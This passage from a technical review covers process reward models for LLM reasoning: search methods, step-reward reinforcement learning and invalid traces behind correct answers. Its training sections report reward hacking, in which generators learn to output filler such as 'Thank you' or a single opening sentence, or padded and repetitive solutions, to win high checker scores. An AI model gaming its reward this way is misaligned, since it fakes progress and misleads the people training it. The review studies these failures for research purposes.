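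Even with an inflated score, the top-scoring candidate is still the best guess if the checker's scores are equally noisy for all candidates. But if the scores of wrong steps vary more than those of sound ones, adding candidates can make the choice worse, because a large pool is likely to contain a wrong step that outscores every sound one.

Fadeeva and colleagues saw wider searches do worse when they increased the number of prefixes and candidates together, from 1 to 8 each, on 100 problems from each of three datasets. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, whose training problems had supplied the checker's training data. Its accuracy with step scores began to fall at about five prefixes on OlympiadBench and at about three on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

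*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several tree searches with best-of-N, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model made for it. None of the searches beat best-of-N, although they required more computation. Of the searches, Monte Carlo tree search and beam search did best. The comparison covered only 23 problems, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for either approach.

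They attribute the problem to step scores being poor estimates of a prefix's value and becoming less reliable deeper into the solution. Best-of-N partly avoids this because it scores only complete traces. A tree search must act on the intermediate scores, so errors in them determine which solutions get finished.

### Beam search with perfect scores

More accurate scores would help, but beam search can fail even when they are exact. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove this with an example in which a generator writes a string of $H$ zeros and ones, each equally likely. The reward for a finished string is

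- 1 if the first digit is 0 and the whole second half is zeros;
- $2^{1-H/2}$ if the first digit is 1;
- 0 otherwise.

With $H = 20$, any string that starts with 1 earns 1/512, or about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 earns the full reward only if its last ten digits are all 0, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so its expected reward is 1/1,024, half as much. These expected rewards stay the same until the tenth digit.

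Beam search with these exact values ranks prefixes that start with 1 above those that start with 0. There are 512 prefixes of ten digits that start with 1, so a beam of up to 512 drops all those that start with 0. The search ends with a reward of 0.002. A sampler that picks digits in proportion to the same values starts with 0 a third of the time. It then always writes zeros in the second half, because any other digit there has a value of zero. Its average reward is slightly more than 1/3.

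This example depends on partial rewards, which most maths benchmarks don't have. When answers are either right or wrong, a search that has exact values and considers every possible next step will always reach a right answer, if one exists, by following the highest value. The best next step has a value at least as high as the current prefix, so the value never falls, and a finished trace with a value above zero must be correct. In maths, beam search therefore fails because the scores are inaccurate or because the candidates don't include good steps.

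Sampling has its own weakness when scores are inaccurate. In another example, Rohatgi and colleagues consider a checker whose scores are one step late, so each score reflects the prefix without its latest step. Every candidate for the next step then gets the same score, and a sampler that only moves forward gets no guidance. A method that can go back could still use the score, because it contains information about the previous step.

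### Random backtracking

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, called VGB, is a random walk through the tree of prefixes. Let $\hat V$ be the estimated value of a prefix. From the current prefix $r$, the program can add a step $s$ or delete the latest one, with weights

$$\text{add } s:\ \ p_{\mathrm{LM}}(s \mid q, r)\,\hat V(q, r, s), \qquad \text{delete the latest step}:\ \ \hat V(q, r).$$

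It chooses at random in proportion to these weights. Half the time it stays where it is, which the mathematical analysis requires. The walk can't go back from an empty prefix or forward from a finished trace.

If the estimates are exact, the weights for adding a step sum to the value of the current prefix, so going forward and going back are equally likely. If the checker overrates the prefix, going back becomes more likely. Suppose the checker gives "3 × 60 = 180 metres a week" an estimated value of 0.6, but the possible next steps average only 0.2. The weight for deleting the line is then three times the total weight for continuing, so the program goes back 75% of the time, without needing a separate rule for when to backtrack.

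Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this walk can reach the intended distribution even with inaccurate scores. They assume that each estimated value is within a fixed factor of the true one and that the program can score finished traces exactly. The number of moves must then grow roughly with the square of the trace length. Because the walk may stop at an unfinished prefix and need a restart, the total grows roughly with the cube of the length, though they note that a small change reduces this to the square.

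Scoring a finished trace exactly requires the answer key, which isn't available when a model solves a new maths problem. Without exact scores, the walk isn't guaranteed to reach the intended distribution. If the estimates are accurate enough on average, though, it still gives most good traces a probability that isn't far below the intended one. The bound on the number of moves is then much larger, growing with the fifth power of the length.

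The main experiments on VGB use small tasks, such as completing strings of brackets, writing test cases for a Python function and writing sentences without the letter "e". They don't include a maths benchmark. On the bracket task, no setting of either rival method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. On the Python task, the lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the intended distribution than those from forward-only sampling, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. These benefits mostly required extra computation.

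### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva and colleagues keep the random sampling but don't backtrack. Their method, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC), generates several traces independently and takes a majority vote among the answers. Two checkers influence the choice of steps while the generator writes each trace. One estimates $C(s_t)$ (written $V$ in their paper), the probability that the new step is correct. The other estimates the probability that the prefix including that step will lead to the right answer.

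The method starts from an ideal distribution over complete traces, proportional to the generator's probability multiplied by the product of the step scores raised to a power $\alpha$. The power sets how far to trust the checker. At $\alpha = 0$, the checker has no influence, and larger values concentrate the distribution on traces that the checker rates highly. To draw from this distribution one step at a time, the program would have to choose each step with probability

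$$p(s_t \mid q, r) \propto p_{\mathrm{LM}}(s_t \mid q, r)\; C(s_t)^{\alpha}\; Q_\alpha(q, r, s_t).$$

The first two factors resemble GRACE's rule. The third, $Q_\alpha$, is the product of the later steps' scores, raised to the power $\alpha$ and averaged over all the ways the generator might continue. It is needed because a step can be correct without leading to a solution.

Computing $Q_\alpha$ would require sampling many continuations for each candidate. Fadeeva and colleagues instead train the forecasting model on soft Monte Carlo labels, with ten continuations per prefix. They also raise its forecast $\hat Q$ to the power $\alpha$, which departs from the formula when $\alpha$ isn't 1. For example, if the checker gave only scores of 0 and 1, raising them to a power would change nothing, so the forecast in the exact rule would have no exponent. The practical rule therefore tends to give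 high forecasts more weight than the ideal distribution does.

To choose a step, the generator proposes one candidate at a time. The program accepts it with probability

$$w = \big(C(s_t)\,\hat Q(q, r, s_t)\big)^{\alpha}$$

and otherwise asks for another. If it rejects five in a row, it picks one of those five at random in proportion to $w/(1-w)$. Dividing by $1-w$ corrects for the fact that candidates with low weights are more likely to end up among the rejected ones.

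The table shows invented scores for three candidates that could follow "3 × 60 = 180 metres each time he goes out".

| Candidate | Step score | Forecast | $w$ at $\alpha = 1$ | $w$ at $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 × 7 = 1,260 metres a week. | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | below 0.0001 |
| A week has 7 days. | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| 180 × 3 = 540 metres a week. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

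A search using only the step score would choose the remark about the week. Adding the forecast puts the third candidate first. At $\alpha = 10$, the program still rejects this candidate almost two times in three. If half of all proposals are this candidate, the program rejects five proposals in a row about 37% of the time. It then almost certainly picks this candidate if it is among the five.

In the experiments with $\alpha = 10$, the program rejected all five proposals and used this fallback in 67% of steps on average, ranging from 20% on MATH to 83% on CommonsenseQA. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that accepted steps follow the intended distribution exactly if the scores are exact, but the fallback only approximates that distribution. When the candidates' scores are as far apart as in the table, the fallback is close to picking the highest-scoring of the five candidates.

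### Results with a small generator

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the generator and two versions of a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the checkers. VGSC and beam search each used five traces and five candidates per step. The tests were MATH, OlympiadBench, ScienceQA, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and Knights and Knaves (puzzles about truth-tellers and liars). The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the estimated computation per problem in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations).

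| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five sets | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 2 |
| Plain voting, 25 traces | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 45 |
| Weighted voting, 25 traces | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 253 |
| Beam search, step scores | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 339 |
| Beam search, step scores, then voting | 78.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 340 |
| Beam search, forecasts | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 211 |
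| Beam search, forecasts, then voting | 79.0 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 217 |
| Particle method, 25 particles | 78.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 288 |
| VGSC, $\alpha = 10$ | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 290 |

Beam search on step scores was more accurate than a single sample in maths but less accurate on all three other sets. On ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 44.8%, despite using about 160 times as much computation by the average estimate. Much of this loss came from returning the highest-scoring completed trace. Taking a vote among the completed traces instead raised accuracy to 62.1% with the same search procedure.

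One reason may be that a trace can score highly without making progress toward the answer. Fadeeva and colleagues give an example with a sequence in which each term is one more than twice the previous term. The task is to decide how many numbers built from these terms can be prime. Beam search kept writing out terms, past the twentieth, and never reached the argument about primes that the problem required, yet every displayed step after the first scored 1.000.

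Beam search also produced traces that were much more alike. On a scale where 0 means identical wording, the variety among traces for 100 MATH problems was 0.15 with beam search, 0.28 with VGSC at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.49 with ordinary sampling. At least one trace was correct for 78 problems with beam search on step scores, 84 with VGSC and 80 with ordinary sampling. These differences are small for 100 problems, but they suggest that steering towards high step scores doesn't necessarily make it more likely that at least one trace is correct.

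VGSC averages 63.1%, which is 3.7 points above weighted voting. The lead shrinks to 2.0 points when weighted voting uses a trace's lowest step score instead of the product, which raises its average from 59.4% to 61.1%. VGSC's 63.1% is also the best of four settings of $\alpha$ on the test questions. Its averages at 1, 5 and 20 were 59.5%, 61.9% and 62.5%, so it still beat the stronger version of weighted voting at every tested setting from 5 upwards.

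Both checkers contributed to VGSC. With $\alpha = 10$, it averaged 61.8% with step scores alone and 62.4% with forecasts alone. Combining the scores did not help beam search in the same way. Without voting, beam search averaged 53.6% with both scores, better than with step scores alone but five points worse than with forecasts alone. With voting, adding step scores to forecasts made almost no difference.

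### How much computation it takes

The estimates in the table include computation by both the generator and the checkers. VGSC used about 15% more computation than weighted voting over 25 traces. This figure assumes that the two checkers share most of their computation, since they differ only in their last four layers. Fadeeva and colleagues ran them separately and did not measure the computation directly. Counting two full checkers would raise the estimate for VGSC from 290 to about 470 TFLOPs.

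Plain voting needs no checker, so the 290 TFLOPs would be enough to generate about 160 traces instead of 25. The main comparison doesn't include a vote that large. Going from 5 to 25 traces raised the average from 53.0% to 56.2%, but more votes help only if the correct answer is the most common one.

The advantage over weighted voting also depended on the generator. With Llama 3.2 3B, VGSC at $\alpha = 5$ averaged 63.0%, compared with 55.3% for weighted voting over 25 traces, but used more than twice the estimated computation. Beam search on forecasts with voting reached 61.1% with about the same computation as weighted voting. With Gemma 3 4B, VGSC averaged between 69.7% and 70.4%, about the same as weighted voting (70.2%).

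Fadeeva and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with ReProbe, a small checker that takes the generator's hidden states as input and adds very little computation. VGSC then averaged between 53.7% and 56.2%, about the same as the 55.5% for plain voting over 25 traces. At $\alpha = 10$, VGSC used an estimated 35 TFLOPs, compared with 48 for plain voting.

### Noise and systematic mistakes

Fadeeva and colleagues tested how well the methods tolerate an inaccurate checker by adding random noise to its scores. They converted each probability to a logit (the logarithm of its odds), added a random number from a bell curve and converted the result back. They used 100 problems each from MATH, OlympiadBench and ScienceQA. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased. VGSC was comparatively stable, while beam search lost considerably more on ScienceQA.

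Random noise in a checker's scores is easier to overcome than systematic mistakes. Noise raises the score of a bad step in one trace and lowers it in another, so a vote can cancel some of the damage. A checker that is wrong about the task makes the same mistake in every trace. One ScienceQA question asks whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". It would, because "pink" comes between them alphabetically, but the checker gave higher scores to traces that looked for a connection in meaning. Plain voting gave the right answer, while weighted voting and VGSC both gave the wrong one.

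Trusting the checker more makes such mistakes worse. If the logarithm of the score for every complete trace is off by at most $\delta$, Fadeeva and colleagues show that the resulting distribution differs from the one with correct scores by at most

$$\tanh(\alpha\delta/2).$$

This measures the largest possible change in the probability of any set of traces. With $\delta = 0.1$, an error of about 10% in each score, the limit is 0.05 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.46 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.76 at $\alpha = 20$. These are worst cases, but the growth with $\alpha$ is why the best $\alpha$ depends on the checker and the task.

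### Stronger generators

The generators in the VGSC experiments have at most four billion parameters. In 2026, other researchers tried a related approach with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters that reasons before answering. Their method treats ten complete solutions as particles and runs for five rounds. In each round, the same model is prompted to check the steps and score them. If a few solutions hold most of the total weight, the program copies the high-scoring ones. The model then proposes a revision of each solution. The program always accepts a revision that scores higher and sometimes accepts one that scores lower. A weighted vote decides the answer.

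On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, accuracy rose from 76.7% with a plain vote over the original ten solutions to 90.0% after the revisions. On 120 graduate-level science questions, it rose from 65.8% to 71.4%. Weighting the votes on the original solutions by the checker's scores changed accuracy by only about one percentage point on either test, so nearly all the gain came from the revisions. The whole procedure used almost eight times as much compute as the plain vote.

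Much of that gain may be possible without a checker. A method that repeatedly asks the model to combine several solutions into a better one reached 87.8% on AIME, less than one problem away from the checker-guided method's score, and 68.6% on the science questions. It did slightly better than the checker-guided method on another maths competition and cost about 40% less. The experiment tested revision of finished solutions, so it doesn't show what would happen if a checker steered this model's reasoning step by step.

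There appears to be no published comparison of step-level steering and voting on a frontier model. Results from small generators may not carry over to models that reason at length. The small generators' traces in the VGSC experiments averaged between three and eleven steps, while models that reason at length can write hundreds, which gives a pruning search many more chances to drop a sound prefix. These models also often correct their own mistakes, so a search that discards a prefix at its first error may lose a trace that would have reached the right answer.

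## Rewarding steps in training

Reinforcement learning uses the checker's scores to change the generator, which search and selection leave as it is. Training makes highly scored text more likely and poorly scored text less likely, so the generator can learn to always write solutions that the checker overrates, which is called reward hacking. Best-of-N can at worst pick an overrated solution that the generator happened to write.

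### One reward or many

The simplest reward looks only at the final answer $a$ and compares it with the reference answer $a^*$. A process reward adds up scores $r_t$ for the individual steps:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \mathbb{1}(a = a^*), \qquad R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

TIPS uses GRPO, which reinforces or penalises every token of a solution equally when given an outcome reward. Suppose a solution to the sprint problem correctly finds 180 metres per outing, then wrongly multiplies by 7. Training makes both lines less likely. The correct line also appears in successful solutions, whose rewards offset this penalty over many samples, but scoring each step could distinguish the two lines immediately.

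If each of $G$ solutions in a group is correct with probability $p$, the chance that all of them get the same reward and GRPO learns nothing is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

which is 85% for eight solutions and $p = 0.02$. Such groups are common in practice. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned no reward on 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% of those in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares by only about two points each. Step scores can still distinguish between solutions that all have wrong answers.

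Even a crude step reward can improve answers. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, rewarding it for the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. It reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for its final answers. The reward came from a program with access to the reference solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a learned checker would work as well.

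However, the traces got worse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's traces were valid, compared with 40% of the answer-rewarded model's. The step-rewarded model's traces also differed more in length from the reference solutions, by an average of 6.5 steps instead of 3.6, although the reward penalized long traces. The paper's abstract states the opposite of both results.

### Why a sum invites padding

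When a generator's reward is the sum of its step scores, it can increase that reward by writing more steps. As an invented example, suppose a checker gives 0.9 to every valid step and −1 to every wrong one. "Remarks" in the table are true but useless lines such as "A week has 7 days."

| Solution to the sprint problem | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct steps, ending in 540 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
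| Three remarks, then the same two steps | 0.9 five times | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Three remarks, one correct step, then 180 × 7 = 1,260 | 0.9 four times, −1 | 2.6 | −1 |

The padded wrong solution gets a higher reward than the short correct one. Averaging the step rewards would stop rewarding length itself, but padding would still reduce the effect of the mistake. The last solution averages 0.52 with its remarks and −0.05 without them.

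If the reward for each step were exactly its advantage, padding a solution with extra steps would not raise the total reward, because the rewards would sum to the final value minus the starting value. But a real checker only estimates advantages, so a generator can still learn to write the kinds of steps whose contribution the checker overestimates.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw training on summed scores fail almost immediately. In one of their examples, a trace has three steps that describe what to do and six that carry it out, some of them wrong. The summed reward made the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, which pushed the model towards planning without ever solving the problem. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. (A training step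 here is one update of the generator, not a line of reasoning.)

### Rewarding the worst step

The alternative that Cheng and colleagues propose, PURE, rewards a solution for its lowest step score. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a trace of $n$ steps, the total reward that training credits to step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

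An extra step can lower the minimum or leave it alone, but can't raise it. The rule needs little new code, because the program only has to rescale each score before adding them up as usual:

$$r_t^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_t.$$

With a small temperature $\tau$, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1.

Using the minimum loses part of the expected benefit of step rewards, because valid steps before the mistake share its penalty. The rationale is that those steps led the generator into the mistake. In the nine-step trace, PURE made every step less likely, as an outcome reward would have, but it lowered the probability of the first wrong step most.

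Cheng and colleagues trained a checker on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent. The last column shows results for training that combined step scores on every problem with an answer check on a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Step scores only (PURE) | Step scores and some answers |
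|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores alone worked about as well as training with checked answers, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH with around 30% as many training steps. Combining the two worked best for all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination's five-point lead over answers alone comes mostly from one competition set, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and answers alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, its lead is about 0.6 points, while the other two models keep a lead of about 3.5 points.

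These results come from the best saved version of each model, which matters for PURE without answers. Around step 270, the checker's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The checker reads from left to right, so its high scores for these openings could not reflect the fact that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step scores alone. Someone without reference answers would have had trouble knowing when to stop training.

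An answer check didn't prevent every failure either. In a combined run with the weight of the step scores doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right number. These solutions passed the answer check, the step checker didn't flag them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Reasons for leaving step rewards out

DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model without a process reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking solutions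 and guiding search, but not worth the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

The third reason, reward hacking, isn't limited to step scores. DeepSeek also saw it with a learned model that scored how helpful responses were, and warns that such hacking can worsen performance on complex reasoning.

A broader search for a workable step reward also failed. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two artificial tasks, one about restaurant prices and one about logical implications. Half the problems had no valid answer, and the model was supposed to say so. The team split traces into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They scored the steps with a language model, rules that compared intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty, and tried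 several ways to combine these scores with the outcome reward. None gave a useful training signal on either task with any of the models.

This null result appears in an appendix without figures, so we can't tell how close any design came. The price problems were also extremely hard for these models, and GRPO with outcome rewards taught all three to answer "Unknown" every time. Inserting a correct solution into each group worked much better, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.0% to 99.3%. Perhaps these models lacked an example of a correct solution, which better scoring of their failed attempts couldn't provide.

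Other results on logical reasoning favour step rewards. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training only on outcomes made models worse at abductive problems, where the task is to explain given facts. Giving step rewards 20% of the weight fixed this, and gains on deductive problems were largest when step rewards had 80% of the weight.

A separate checker may also duplicate what the generator learns anyway. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning without step labels made DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B good at telling valid steps from flawed ones. On hard problems, however, models that judged their own solutions still accepted many wrong ones.

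### Reward Under Attack

In the PURE experiments, the checker's scores were useful for a while before the generator learned to exploit them. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of exploitation in *Reward Under Attack*, using two families of process reward models. Skywork's models estimate the chance of success, so they used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first error, so for that model they used the lowest step score.

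They first had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured how much the scores changed. Some edits altered only the wording. Others should have made the solution wrong for its question, for instance by inserting a false assumption or pairing the solution with a different problem. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 1 for the 7-billion-parameter model from each family.

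| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption in a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, as it should. The results for swapped questions are less clear, because Tiwari and colleagues' description doesn't match their averages. They write that Qwen mostly kept its high scores when the question changed, while Skywork's usually fell by about 0.8, but on average Qwen's score fell further than Skywork's. The result for a missing question is clearer. Qwen scored solutions almost as highly without the question as with it. A checker can do this if it mainly tests whether each line follows from the previous ones, since a line such as "180 × 3 = 540" is correct arithmetic whatever the question is.

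The main experiment trained a generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a checker's score as the only reward. No program checked the answers during training. The problems came from the 2024 AIME.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter checker, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen's checker, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract combines the two results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The generator trained against Qwen's checker had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a checker that looks for errors does not penalize it. PURE's "Thank you" was rewarded for the same reason.

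The generator trained against Skywork wrote elaborate solutions instead. To find out what the checker liked about them, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, keeping the mathematics the same. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 once they had reworded the trained model's solutions. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording was therefore

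$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, because the checker may also reward a solution's length and structure, which rewording can leave unchanged. The comparison also shows that testing a checker on ordinary solutions can miss phrases it overrates. Rewording had changed the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average when the text came from generators that had never trained against it. During training, a generator can learn to use overrated phrases even if they are rare in normal text.

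Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning, but this overstates the case for the Qwen model, whose scores fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. The training experiment was also close to a worst case, because AIME problems are so hard for a generator of this size that it wrote almost no correct solutions for the checker to reward. Changing its style was therefore the easiest way to raise its score. On easier problems, PURE raised the average accuracy of a model of similar size by nearly seven points without checking answers during training.

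### Keeping the answer check in charge

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, limits the damage a checker can do by using it only where the answers give no guidance. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, the method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones in the same solution. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation:

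$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, and $S_i$ is the number of steps in that solution. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a generator gains nothing from a trick that raises all the sums $c_{i,j}$ for a problem by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover padding, which raises the sums for some steps more than others. If every step in a group scores 0.5, the first two steps of a four-step solution have above-average sums and become more likely, while both steps of a two-step solution become less likely.

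They trained on MATH with a Qwen process reward model as the checker, then compared the methods on six maths benchmarks. Average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator was as follows.

| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answers (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Final answers (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6 |
| Product of the step scores | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
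| VeriGate without the restriction | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the checker to groups with no right answer made the largest difference. VeriGate's more detailed credit for steps added about one point. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, average accuracy rose from 42.0% with GRPO to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report gains over GRPO of about 20% and 12% for the two generators, which they calculate by averaging the relative gains on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. For example, the larger generator's AIME score rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, a relative gain of about 50% but the equivalent of one more correct answer on a 30-question test.

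They also scored the trained models' solutions to hard problems with Math-Shepherd, a checker not used in training. Solutions from the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the training checker and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The first model had evidently learned to produce solutions that only the training checker scored highly. But both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score didn't come with more correct answers.

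Other methods combine answer checks and step scores differently. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) always uses the answer check and uses step scores only to rank wrong solutions against each other. *Posterior-GRPO* (2025), a method for programming tasks, rewards good reasoning only when the program passes its tests. The paper reports a 4.5% improvement over training on outcomes alone. However, its reasoning checker can't help on problems where every attempt fails, which is where VeriGate uses one.

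### Updating the checker

A generator can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed checker during training. PRIME, a 2025 method built on implicit process rewards, keeps retraining the checker on the outcomes of the generator's latest solutions. Solutions that score well but reach wrong answers then become negative examples for the checker. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on their five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for their own model trained on answers alone. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their training differed in other ways and PRIME also rewards correct answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the step scores contributed.

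Many proofs have no final answer to compare with a reference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a grader that reads a complete proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A grader trained only to match human scores could give the right score while inventing the flaws, so DeepSeek trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real. When DeepSeek added this judgement to the grader's reward, the average quality of the grader's critiques, as measured by that same second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

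The grader then supplied the reward for training a proof writer. With a large amount of computation at answer time, the resulting system reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These scores describe the whole system, including its search at answer time, so they don't isolate the gain from checking the grader.

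### Keeping graders away from the trace

Rewarding a model for how its chain of thought reads can change the text without changing the behaviour behind it. OpenAI (2026) states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Such graders can still score an answer, or a finished proof like those in DeepSeekMath-V2, but they can't score the private reasoning that led to it. Hiding the chain of thought from graders therefore means giving up the step-by-step feedback that PURE and VeriGate rely on.

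## Correct answers with invalid or unimportant steps

A model has one less reason to write a misleading trace if graders don't see it, but the trace can still contain invalid steps. Among GRACE's GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, a human reader found major mistakes in 5%. Such errors are hard to count in ordinary prose because readers can disagree about what a line means. Two studies from September 2026 use more objective measurements. One uses a program to check every step in solutions to artificial problems, and the other measures how much each step changes the outcome.

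### Problems whose steps a program can check

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a benchmark of artificial word problems in the style of GSM8K. A program writes each problem and records which quantities the solution needs and how they depend on one another. One problem gives four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
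- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The reference trace gives each quantity a letter:

1. Ilea per manatee: $w = 18$.
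2. Manatees per salt marsh: $A = 3 + w = 21$.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: $Q = A = 21$.
4. Organs per manatee: $m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16$.
5. Organs per salt marsh: $z = A \times m = 21 \times 16 = 14$.

The walruses play no part. A trace is valid if the program can read it and it passes four checks:

- Every letter has a definition before a later step uses it.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes.
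- The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
- The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

If step 4 used $A + w$ instead of $Q + w$, the result would still be 16, because $A$ and $Q$ are both 21. But the trace would fail the second check, because it would count manatees as organs.

### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch. Every trace in its training data was valid and contained only the steps the question needed. The training problems required up to 15 operations (the manatee problem requires five), and the tests went up to 23, with 4,096 problems at each level. The figures in the table are percentages.

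| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Of those traces, share with no syntax or arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 78.1 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 51.2 |

On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had an invalid trace. The program detected the fault in 366 of these from the trace alone, usually because it couldn't read the trace. One such trace used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u. The program detected the fault in the other 384 only by comparing the trace with the problem, and nearly all of them had a step that used the wrong quantities.

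A checker needs to see the problem to find errors of this kind. A checker that tests only whether each line is consistent with the lines before it would accept all 384 traces. This weakness is realistic, since the Qwen process reward model in the reward-hacking experiments scored solutions almost as highly without the problem as with it.

A valid trace was still strong evidence of a correct answer. On the hardest problems, 94% of valid traces ended in the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A valid trace could end in a wrong answer because the program doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one such trace, the last step used all the right quantities but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard.

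### How a wrong step leaves the answer intact

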